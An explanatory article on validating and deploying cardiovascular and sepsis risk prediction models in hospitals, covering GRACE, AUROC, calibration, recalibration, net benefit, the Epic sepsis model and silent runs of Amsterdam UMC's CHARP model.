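# Using cardiovascular risk prediction models in hospitals: validation, workflow and medical-device regulation

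## What is a cardiovascular risk model, and what do hospitals use it for?

A cardiovascular risk prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a stated event, such as death or a heart attack, within a stated time. General practitioners use such models mostly on people who feel well, to decide who should take a preventive drug. In secondary care, meaning hospital and specialist care, the patients are already ill and the decisions are more immediate, such as how soon to investigate the coronary arteries or whether someone can safely go home.

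A risk model becomes part of clinical decision support (CDS) when software gives a clinician the model's output for a patient, or advice based on it, while the clinician is making a decision about that patient. Risk models and CDS overlap only partly, because a nurse can calculate a risk score by hand, and much decision support, such as drug allergy warnings, contains no risk model.

### GRACE, a points score

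The standard hospital example is the GRACE score, named after the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events, the international registry used to develop it. It covers acute coronary syndrome (ACS), which includes heart attacks and unstable angina, conditions in which the blood supply to the heart muscle suddenly falls. Some of these patients have a persistent elevation of the "ST segment" on the electrocardiogram (ECG), which usually means a blocked artery, and the team tries to reopen it at once without waiting for a score. Risk varies widely among patients without that sign, so the score helps doctors decide whether and when to do coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries through a catheter. Doctors can insert a stent during the same procedure.

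The score has eight inputs, which Everett, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the impact of the GRACE risk score on the management*, list in their protocol for UKGRIS, a trial of GRACE in English hospitals:

- age
- heart rate
- systolic blood pressure
- Killip class, a bedside grade of heart failure from I (none) to IV (shock)
- creatinine in the blood, a marker of kidney function
- raised cardiac biomarkers, such as troponin, which leak from injured heart muscle
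- cardiac arrest on admission
- ST-segment deviation on the ECG

Each value adds points to a total, which corresponds to a probability. A total of 108 or less counts as low risk, 109 to 140 as intermediate and 141 or more as high. *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023) reports that 35.5% of the 3,050 patients recruited for UKGRIS were at low risk, 34.7% at intermediate risk and 28.6% at high risk. The rest had no score.

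Guidelines base treatment partly on the patient's predicted risk. For ACS without ST elevation, the American *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Management Guideline* (Rao, 2025) recommends angiography during the admission for patients at intermediate or high risk who are suitable for a stent or bypass surgery. For low-risk patients, doctors may either do the same or use non-invasive tests to select who needs angiography. It is reasonable to do it within 24 hours for high-risk patients (a GRACE score above 140 is one marker), while a wait of 48 to 72 hours does not appear to harm the others. Unstable patients, such as those whose chest pain persists despite drugs, need angiography within two hours of admission whatever their score.

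In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a different threshold. Its *Quality statement 2* says hospitals should assess these patients with an established score that predicts six-month mortality, such as GRACE. GPnotebook's *management of unstable angina* lists NICE's five bands of predicted six-month mortality: lowest (1.5% or below), low (up to 3%), intermediate (up to 6%), high (up to 9%) and highest (above 9%). Doctors should consider angiography within 72 hours for anyone above 3%. In its visual summary, *NSTEMI/unstable angina*, NICE also tells them to balance the possible benefits of treatment against the risk of bleeding, which GRACE does not estimate.

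A 3% risk of death means little unless the time period is stated. Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues report in *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome* that 140 points on the current version of GRACE corresponds to a 3% risk of dying in hospital. The NICE figure is a 3% risk of dying within six months. A patient with a 2% risk of dying in hospital and a 5% risk of dying within six months would therefore qualify for angiography within 72 hours under the NICE rule, but fall below the 140-point line for angiography within 24 hours.

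One reason to use a risk score is that doctors' own assessments of risk can be inaccurate. Everett and colleagues describe a "risk-treatment paradox", in which lower-risk patients are more likely than higher-risk ones to get angiography and intensive drug treatment, and attribute it partly to inaccurate, subjective risk assessment. Rao adds that GRACE has predicted death or heart attack better than physicians' own judgement. This suggests that the score contains useful information, but it takes a trial to show whether patients do better when doctors see it.

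### Models that learn from records or from the ECG

A points score gives each input a fixed number of points and adds them up. A machine-learning model can let the effect of one input depend on the others, so a fast heart rate may count differently at age 45 than at age 85. In 2025 Wenzl and colleagues published a machine-learning model of one-year mortality as part of GRACE 3.0. They developed it on registry records of 400,054 patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, using the original eight GRACE inputs plus sex. Their algorithm, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

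The method can use more than nine inputs. A hospital could feed an algorithm hundreds of fields from the electronic health record (EHR). But staff fill in these records for care and administration, and the entries can be wrong. Carroll, Boodhoo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in UK Hospital Medicine*, cite an analysis of NHS data in which experts confirmed, at best, 36.4% of the heart failure admissions identified by diagnostic codes. A model trained on those codes would learn to predict who is given a heart failure code as much as who has heart failure.

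Computers have read ECGs since the 1970s, according to Carroll and colleagues. Conventional programs measure intervals and heights on the trace and apply rules to them. An AI-ECG model, typically a neural network, takes in the recorded voltages and learns which patterns go with a diagnosis or a later event. GRACE uses only one yes-or-no item from the ECG, whether there is ST deviation, while a standard ten-second recording from 12 leads, at 500 samples a second, contains 60,000 numbers. Some of these carry information that a cardiologist would not normally read off the trace, such as signs of a weakly pumping heart, which doctors usually confirm by ultrasound. However, nobody can check the model's result by hand, as they can with a points table.

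### What a model has to specify

Before a hospital can judge any of these models, it needs five things in writing: the population, the outcome, the time horizon, when staff will use the model, and what action will follow from the result. For GRACE in UKGRIS, the population was adults in hospital with suspected ACS without ST elevation, the outcome was death, and the time horizon was six months. Staff calculated the score on paper within 12 hours of admission, and the action was a list of recommended treatments for each risk band.

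Changing any of the five can make a good model useless. GRACE assumes that doctors already suspect or have confirmed ACS, so Rao warns against using it as a diagnostic tool. It would still produce a score for someone with a pulled chest muscle. As for the outcome, the TIMI score, another points score for much the same patients, predicts death, heart attack or *urgent revascularisation* (an unplanned stent or bypass) within 14 days. Revascularisation depends partly on doctors' decisions, so the two scores are not interchangeable. The moment also matters, because a heart rate taken after a day of treatment describes a different situation from one taken on arrival.

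The action is probably the easiest item to leave vague. The patients at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most from treatment. Wenzl and colleagues built a separate model to predict how much a patient would gain from early angiography. Old age and high creatinine contributed most to predicted one-year mortality, yet the patients with a high predicted benefit tended to be younger and to have lower creatinine. An accurate mortality model can therefore be a poor guide to which patients should have angiography first.

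The time horizon of a prediction changes the task more than anything else. For example, a hospital might use a model to estimate a heart failure patient's risk of death within two years just once, at discharge. The estimate depends largely on facts that change slowly, such as age and kidney function, and a blood result that arrives a few hours late hardly matters. The response is also slow. Clinicians adjust drugs, arrange specialist follow-up and perhaps talk with the patient about what they want.

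A model that predicts events within the next 24 hours has to be run repeatedly during the stay, because yesterday's prediction is out of date. Recent changes in blood pressure, breathing and heart rhythm matter much more than they do over longer periods, and a late blood result may arrive after the event. Someone has to be free to go to the bedside, including at night. The event is also far less likely in any one 24-hour window than over a longer period, so there are more false alarms for each correct one.

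### How to measure accuracy

An example with invented figures illustrates that effect. Suppose a hospital applies a six-month mortality model to 1,000 patients. It picks a threshold, the predicted risk at which it will act, and flags everyone at or above it.

| | Died within six months | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

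Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags (70 of 100, or 70%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag (720 of 900, or 80%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event (70 of 250, or 28%). A lower threshold would catch some of the 30 missed deaths but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse.

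Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. It does not depend on a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is also called the c-statistic when the outcome is yes-or-no. Pairing each of the 100 patients who died with each of the 900 who survived gives 90,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher score, with ties counting half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Everett and colleagues report a c-statistic of 0.81 for GRACE in predicting death up to six months after discharge, which here would mean the right order in 72,900 pairs. They report 0.73 for death or heart attack.

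If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity on the 24-hour task as in the table, and 10 patients in 1,000 have the event, it flags 7 of them and 198 of the 990 others. PPV drops from 28% to about 3%. To get back to 28% with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 98%. The hospital would also get new flags every day.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the share of patients who have the event. If the 250 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 28%, the model was well calibrated for that group, since 70 of them died. If a faulty version halved every prediction, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong. A hospital that meant to act at a 10% risk would then be acting at 20%, and would miss patients whose risk was between the two.

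Milder versions of this happen in practice, typically when a model is used in a place or period with a different death rate. In the British data on which Wenzl and colleagues developed their one-year model, about 15% of patients died within a year, compared with about 12% in the seven other countries where they then tested it. Discrimination was the same, with an AUROC of 0.84 both on British patients held back from training and on patients abroad. But the summary measure of over- or underprediction, which should be zero, was −0.34 abroad. On the usual log-odds scale, this means that the actual odds of death were roughly 30% lower than predicted. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have missed this difference. The 95% interval ran from −0.74 to 0.06, so the average error could be nil or much larger, and Wenzl and colleagues judge the calibration acceptable.

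This matters most where treatment depends on an absolute figure, as with the 3% thresholds for angiography. If a hospital only wants to see its sickest patients first, a good ranking may be enough.

### From development to monitoring

A model should pass through several stages before and after it reaches patients. Developers fit it to data on past patients, then check it on other patients from the same source (internal validation) and on patients from elsewhere (external validation). The hospital then does a silent run, applying the model to current patients but hiding the output from the staff treating them. This tests the data feeds and the predictions without affecting care. An impact trial, preferably randomised, then shows whether using the model changes care or outcomes. If it improves either, the hospital can bring the model into routine use, and must then monitor it for drift, a change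 in accuracy over time as patients, care or data recording change. Carroll and colleagues place regulatory approval and procurement after the evidence is gathered and before the model enters clinical work, and they note that problems found in use can send a product back for redesign. Few models reach the later stages. Carroll and colleagues report that most published studies of medical AI are still retrospective, and in intensive care the number of new models has grown with little progress towards testing them prospectively.

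## How does a hospital test whether a model is accurate for its own patients?

A model's published AUROC may not hold at another hospital, where patients, treatment, testing and coding can all differ. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters concerns Epic Systems, the market leader in American EHRs, because many hospitals run the same Epic models and several have published their results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 22 such studies. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. The AUROC of the company's end-of-life index was 0.76, well below Epic's figure of 0.89. Results also varied between hospitals, with the deterioration index's AUROC ranging from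 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one health system.

Part of the difference comes from the mix of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer and had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered adults aged 65 and over in general and had an AUROC of 0.82. Ranking patients by risk is easier in a mixed group because many of them are obviously at low risk. If a hospital opens blocked arteries faster than the hospitals in the training data did, fewer of its patients will die than the model predicts. Two hospitals may also code the same admission differently, which can change the recorded outcome. *Opportunities and Challenges of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Primary Prevention* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent outcome definitions and incomplete records among the main obstacles for models used in general practice,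 and hospital data have the same weaknesses.

Missing test results are easy to overlook. A doctor who doesn't order a troponin test usually thinks a heart attack is unlikely, so a missing result suggests a lower-risk patient. It is much less informative at a hospital that tests everyone with chest pain. Some models also need a particular result to work reliably. Version 2 of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. For this reason, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at the University of Michigan.

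### A test on past records

A hospital can learn a good deal about a model's accuracy for its own patients from records it already holds. For example, it could use them to test a model that predicts six-month mortality in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome (ACS).

The analysts first write down which patients they will include and what counts as the event. For example, they might include every adult admitted with suspected ACS over two years and count death from any cause within six months. The last admission must then be at least six months old, and the analysts need a link to a death register because hospital records miss many deaths at home. For a model that runs repeatedly, they also have to choose whether to judge it per stay or per prediction, which makes a big difference to the results. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that a sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 and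 a PPV of 13% per stay, but 0.75 and 2% when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

Next, the analysts rebuild each input as it stood at the moment of prediction. If staff will use the model 12 hours after arrival, the analysts exclude a creatinine result that reached the record at hour 14, even if a nurse drew the blood at hour 10. They also exclude diagnosis codes that clerks add after discharge. Using information that nobody would have had at the time is called data leakage, and it makes the model look more accurate than it is. Where a value is missing, the analysts must fill it in by the same rule that the live software will use.

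Some inputs are available in time but reflect what staff already suspect. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A hospital can check for this problem by counting only predictions made before staff acted. Wong and colleagues did so for version 2, moving the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC range across four health systems fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

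The number of events limits what the test can show, however many patients there are in total. A sensitivity of 70% measured on 100 deaths has a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. On 20 deaths, the interval is about 50% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, and more for a detailed assessment of calibration. A small hospital may need to go back several years to find enough events, which means including patients who received older treatments.

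The analysts then calculate the AUROC and check calibration, for example by sorting patients by predicted risk, splitting them into ten equal groups, and comparing each group's average prediction with the share who died. They also need the sensitivity, specificity and PPV at the threshold the hospital intends to use, because a threshold that works at another hospital may not work there. Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 on Epic's score to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory would have needed 37.

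The analysts then repeat the measurements by sex, age and ethnicity. A model that overpredicts for men and underpredicts for women can still be right on average, and only separate calibration checks will reveal the errors. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates, scores and AUROCs across groups. They found that performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, with no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity made an independent difference. But only 32 of Michigan's 1,345 sepsis cases were in Asian patients and 45 in Hispanic patients, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. More data would not fix a second problem, which is that the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the test does not count those cases as sepsis, so it does not record an error when the model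 misses them too.

Finally, the hospital should run the score it already uses, such as GRACE, on the same patients. If the new model has an AUROC of 0.84 and GRACE has one of 0.83, the gain may not justify another piece of software.

### Recalibration

If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital may be able to correct them without building a new model. The usual method is a formula with two numbers, a and b, which the analysts estimate from local data:

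logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% but only 12% of patients have the event. The logits of 20% and 12% are −1.39 and −1.99. With b fixed at 1, a is the difference, about −0.61, and a prediction of 20% becomes 12%. The same shift turns 5% into 2.8% and 50% into 35%. If the hospital acts at a predicted risk of 10%, patients whose original prediction was between 10% and about 17% would now fall below that threshold.

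The subtraction is exact only for a patient whose prediction was 20%. In a real group, predictions vary widely, so the same shift leaves the new average slightly above 12%. For example, if half the patients had predictions of 5% and half had predictions of 35%, the new average would be 12.7%. Analysts therefore estimate *a* by fitting a logistic regression to all the patients. Wenzl and colleagues reported an estimate of this kind, −0.34, for their model outside Britain.

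The slope b corrects predictions that are too spread out or too close together. A value below 1 means that the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low, typically because the model overfits its training data. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot improve the AUROC. The analysts should also test the recalibrated model on patients whose data they did not use to estimate a and b, for example by estimating a and b on the first year of data and testing on the second.

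It makes sense to look for the cause before applying the formula. A lower death rate due to better treatment is a good reason to recalibrate. But if the predictions are too high because the laboratory reports creatinine in a different unit from the one the model uses, adjusting a and b will correct the average prediction while leaving individual patients' predictions wrong.

### Net benefit

Neither the AUROC nor calibration tells a hospital whether acting on the model is better than simply treating everyone. Net benefit addresses this by putting correct flags and false alarms on one scale:

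net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of flagged patients who have the event, FP the number of flagged patients who do not, n the total number of patients, and t the threshold. The last term is the weight given to a false positive relative to a true positive. A hospital willing to treat at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

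In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 120 have the event. At a 10% threshold, the model flags 300 patients, of whom 80 have the event. Its net benefit is 80/1,000 − (220/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), or 0.056. Treating everyone reaches all 120 patients who have the event but treats 880 others unnecessarily, for a net benefit of 0.120 − 0.880 × (0.1/0.9), or 0.022. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Compared with treating everyone, using the model avoids 660 unnecessary treatments but misses 40 events. The 10% threshold counts each missed event as equal to nine unnecessary treatments, so the misses offset 360 of the 660, leaving a net gain equivalent to avoiding 300 unnecessary treatments.

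The answer depends on how many unnecessary treatments the hospital considers as bad as one missed event. If it chose 19 (a threshold of 5%), the same list of 300 patients would have a net benefit of 0.068, compared with 0.074 for treating everyone. In practice the hospital would lower the model's threshold and get a longer list, but at a low enough threshold no model is worth using instead of treating everyone. It is therefore sensible to calculate net benefit over the range of thresholds that the hospital's doctors consider reasonable, and to do the same for the existing score.

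The formula gives a net benefit above zero only if the PPV is higher than t. Here the PPV is 27%, well above the 10% threshold. The calculation assumes that the treatment helps the patients who receive it, which a test on past records cannot confirm.

### The Epic sepsis model in 2021 and since

The best-known local test of a hospital prediction model concerns sepsis, but the same kind of test would work for a cardiac model supplied with the EHR. Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on a retrospective cohort of 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis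 Model in Question*, 2021).

The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83. Patel and colleagues report that at a score of 6, the model detected 33% of the stays with sepsis, with a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. By the rule above, a list with that PPV has a positive net benefit only for a hospital that would accept more than seven false alarms for each correct one.

Much of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes, and University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have bought a model that predicted something other than what its doctors wanted to know. Michigan's result was not unusual,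 as the same version had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.72 at nine other hospitals in the review by Patel and colleagues.

Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates version 2 to November 2022 and describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data. Its outcome is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with failing organs. Wong, who also led the 2021 study, tested it with colleagues on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Version 1 ran silently alongside, which allowed a direct comparison:

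| Per hospital stay, across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic now sells version 2, which performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. The 2021 figures therefore apply only to the many hospitals that still use version 1. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

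All four systems in the study had first tuned the model on their own records, so the results do not apply to a hospital that uses it without tuning. Version 2 was also sending alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts could have counted as correct only because they prompted the orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

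### What "prospective" meant in Maine

*Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a first diagnosis of coronary heart disease within a year. The data came from an exchange that pools records from 35 hospitals and 34 health centres in the US state of Maine. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.952 in a "retrospective" cohort of 1,042,124 people and 0.888 in a "prospective" cohort of 1,040,158. It also calls the second cohort an external validation.

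In this study, "prospective" means that the model was tested on a later set of records, not that it made its predictions before the outcomes happened, as most readers would assume. The first cohort's inputs came from the year to September 2016 and its outcomes from the following year. For the second cohort, both periods were a year later. Both cohorts came from the same exchange, so the second must include most of the same people. This is a fair test of whether the model remains accurate a year later in Maine, but not of whether it works elsewhere or on a live data feed. Wong and colleagues use "prospective" in a stronger sense, for scores that the software produced in real time during care. Patel and colleagues even apply the label to the 2021 Michigan study. A hospital should therefore ignore the label and check when the software calculated the predictions, and from what data.

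Even on this easier test, the AUROC fell noticeably, and by more than the drop reported in the abstract. The abstract gives both figures for the final model, but in the results they belong to a combination of several algorithms. The single XGBoost model that the researchers chose for use had an AUROC of 0.871 in the later cohort.

Missing test results may explain some of the drop. Zhang and colleagues treated every missing laboratory test as normal, reasoning that doctors skip tests when they think the risk is low. Between the two cohorts, the share of people with an abnormal HDL cholesterol result fell from 7.6% to 2.9%. Maine's population can't have changed that much in a year, so doctors probably ordered fewer tests or the exchange received fewer results. Either would have made patients look healthier in the model's data.

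The outcome is also open to doubt, because some of the "new" cases were probably existing disease given a matching code for the first time. The researchers excluded people with a diagnosis of coronary disease recorded in the input year, yet the later cohort includes 1,821 people with a heart attack and 1,620 with angina recorded in that same year.

The AUROC overstates how well the model would separate patients in a hospital, because a fifth of the cohort was under 19. A 75-year-old is easy to rank above a child, and a cardiology ward has few children. The model also put more than half of the people who were later diagnosed (8,367 of 15,768) in the lowest risk band. The two highest bands together held 573 people and about 1.4% of the cases. In the top band, 11 of 19 people (58%) were diagnosed, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 80%.

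### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two checklists help hospitals find this sort of problem in a published study. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, lists 27 items that researchers should report, whether their model is a simple regression or a neural network. The items include where and when the data were collected, who was eligible, how the researchers defined the outcome and each predictor, how they chose the sample size and handled missing values, and how the model performed overall and in subgroups. The checklist also covers fairness and access to the data, the code and the model itself. A hospital needs most of these details to repeat the test on its own patients. However, a study can report every item and still be poorly done.

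PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether to believe the results. It has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation, in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For example, reviewers ask whether the predictors would have been available when the model was used, whether the researchers defined the outcome in the same way for everyone, and whether there were enough events. Reviewers would consider the heart attacks in the Maine input year under outcome and the missing tests under analysis.

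PROBAST+AI also includes a separate assessment of applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the reader's own. Applicability is easy to confuse with bias. Patel and colleagues, who used the original PROBAST, had concerns about bias in a study of Epic's readmission model at Swiss hospitals, partly because its results might not hold in the United States. That limits the study's applicability to US hospitals, but for a hospital in Zurich it would be the most relevant study of the set.

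### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association asks about local testing in its yearly survey of hospital technology. In 2024, 82% of the hospitals that used predictive models said they had tested at least some of them for accuracy, and 74% for bias. The share that reported testing all or most of their models was 71% for accuracy, up from 63% in 2023, and 57% for bias, up from 44%. These are still the latest figures on testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models in the 2025 survey, but it covered adoption and suppliers, not testing.

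These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test their models for accuracy. About half of the hospitals replied in 2024, usually through whoever knew most about their IT, and 15% of those using models did not know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy. The question in the most recent questionnaire, AHA (2025), also gives sensitivity or specificity as examples of accuracy and does not mention calibration, so a hospital could answer yes without having compared predicted risks with observed event rates. Resources also seem to affect whether hospitals test. Healthcare Dive, reporting on an analysis of the 2023 survey, noted that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. A small independent hospital that buys its models is therefore less likely to test them, even though it has no in-house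 developers who know how they work.

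## What does running a model silently on live patients show?

A silent run tests the model on whatever the EHR contains at that moment, as in daily use, whereas a test on past records uses data that analysts have extracted and cleaned, already knowing what happened to each patient. The silent run shows whether the inputs arrive in time, whether they resemble the model's training data, and how many patients the model would flag each day. Once the outcomes are known, the hospital can also calculate the model's accuracy. Because the software stored each prediction before the outcome happened, the prediction cannot have used information from after it was made.

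Many of the faults found in silent running are mundane. *In Vitro to In Vivo Translation of AI for Clinical Use* (Bunney, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a silent pilot at Stanford of a model that estimates the risk of ACS in patients arriving at the emergency department, so that those at risk get an ECG within ten minutes. The version that programmers rebuilt in the EHR scored ineligible patients, including some under 18. The threshold had lost its fourth decimal place, and someone had entered > instead of ≥. In 21 encounters, the yes-or-no decision did not match the calculated risk. The team corrected such faults over several rounds, and the EHR version agreed with the original model on 96% of decisions. This agreement is good evidence that Stanford installed the model correctly, but it does not show whether the model correctly identifies patients with ACS.

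A silent run can also expose a design flaw in the earlier test. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running custom models in an EHR, gives the example of a test that excluded patients for a reason that emerged only after the moment of prediction. A live model has to score those patients too.

### When live data differ from the training data

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which of them will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney. The team first adjusted for the new patients' younger age and for which kidney was affected, but this barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team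 saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. An AI-ECG model could fail in the same way if the live system supplied recordings with a different sampling rate or filter.

The way missing values are handled can similarly reduce a model's performance. In an intensive care study, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* (2026), changing only this rule lowered the AUROC by 0.13 on data from other hospitals. The live version of a model may also have fewer inputs than the published one. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.874 for a surgical model that ran live with 32 inputs, compared with 0.925 for the version with 58.

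Analysts can look for these problems from the first day, without waiting for outcomes. For each input, they compare the share of missing values and the typical range with those in the training data. If troponin is missing for 20% of past patients and 70% of current ones, the feed is probably broken or slow.

### CHARP at Amsterdam UMC

*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes CHARP, a model Amsterdam UMC built for its own cardiology outpatients, who often return at fixed intervals whatever their risk. CHARP estimates the probability of death or an unplanned cardiac admission within two years of a visit. The aim is to find patients at very low risk who could safely come less often.

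The data cover 307,792 visits by 52,989 patients between 2016 and 2025. After exclusions, the team tested the model on 199,961 visits, and an event followed 16.8% of them. The AUROC was 0.77 and the Brier score was 0.12.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

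A prediction of 10% contributes a squared error of 0.01 if the patient has no event and 0.81 if the patient has one. The Brier score is the average of these errors, so a perfect model would score 0. The score depends on both discrimination and calibration, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. Events followed 16.8% of visits, so a model that predicted 16.8% every time would have a squared error of 0.832², or 0.692, for visits followed by an event and 0.168², or 0.028, for the rest. Its score would be 0.168 × 0.692 + 0.832 × 0.028, or about 0.14. CHARP's score, 0.119 before rounding, is only about 15% better than this baseline, which uses no information about the individual patient.

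The baseline also changes with the event rate, so Brier scores from different groups are not comparable. Among visits by patients with severe kidney disease, 42% led to an event. CHARP's Brier score for these visits was 0.20 against a baseline of 0.24, so its improvement over the baseline is at least as large as where its score was 0.12. Selder and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.188 for a logistic regression with the same inputs, which is worse than the constant prediction. Its AUROC was 0.74, so it ranked patients reasonably well, but its probabilities must have been badly calibrated. Recalibration might have removed much of the gap in Brier scores between the two models, which makes those scores a doubtful basis for comparing them. The AUROCs, 0.77 for CHARP and 0.74 for the regression, are a fairer measure of what the more complex model adds.

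All these figures are retrospective. CHARP has been running silently in the EHR, but Selder and colleagues have not yet published accuracy results from that run. They report only that the software produced daily predictions for all scheduled patients.

### CHARP's safeguards against data leakage

Patients averaged almost six visits each. If some of a patient's visits were in the training data and others in the test data, the model could do well partly by recognising the patient. The team therefore kept all of a patient's visits on the same side of every split. It also cleared the test sets of near-duplicate visits within 90 days, removed outcome fields and raw dates from the inputs, and used only information available by the date of the visit. It excluded visits in the 24 hours before an unplanned admission, because tests done at such a visit may already be part of the admission.

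The 24-hour exclusion prevents leakage, but it is also an example of the design problem in *DEPLOYR*. On the morning of the clinic, nobody knows who will be in a hospital bed by the next day, so the live model scores those patients too. The follow-up rule has a similar effect. The team kept every visit that led to an event, however recent, but kept event-free visits only if they had at least 550 days of follow-up. The most recent visits in the data therefore all led to an event, which may push the predicted risks up slightly. Requiring the full two years for event-free visits hardly changed the results, but that analysis had the same imbalance. A silent run avoids this imbalance, provided the analysts wait two years for every patient.

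### From the data warehouse to the clinic list

At 06:00 each day, CHARP's software retrieves the list of that day's cardiology outpatients from Epic, the hospital's EHR. The patients' data pass through a reporting copy of the EHR to a data warehouse, where the software calculates the model's inputs. A separate computing cluster runs the model and returns the predictions to Epic. Each patient's risk appears in an extra column of the clinic's agenda, and hovering over it shows the five inputs that influenced it most. For now, only researchers can see the risks and inputs.

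A method called SHAP selects the five inputs. It takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. For a patient with a predicted risk of 72%, for example, a high level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, might be near the top of the list. The list explains the calculation but is not a guide to what a cardiologist should treat. Previous admissions also raise the predicted risk, but they can't be changed.

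The silent run should settle at least two doubts about the live feed. The first is whether the live model will have older measurements than it was trained on. The training inputs go up to the date of the visit, so they may include blood pressure or blood results from the visit itself, but the live software runs before the clinic opens. The second is whether the ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, will be missing as often as it was in the past. It was missing for 83% of visits, largely because the software could not extract it from older reports. If newer reports are easier to read, it will be missing less often for reasons unrelated to patients' hearts. That could affect predictions because CHARP treats a missing value as potentially informative.

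### Which errors are dangerous

When a model is used to identify low-risk patients, the dangerous error is predicting low risk for someone who is about to deteriorate, because the hospital might postpone the appointment at which a cardiologist would have noticed. If the prediction is too high, the patient simply keeps the usual appointments.

The most important result of the silent run is the share of "low-risk" patients who have an event. Suppose the hospital plans to schedule less frequent visits for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and the 1,000 patients who qualify have an average predicted risk of 3%. The hospital should expect about 30 events. If 60 happen, the plan is unsafe, even if the AUROC is still 0.77.

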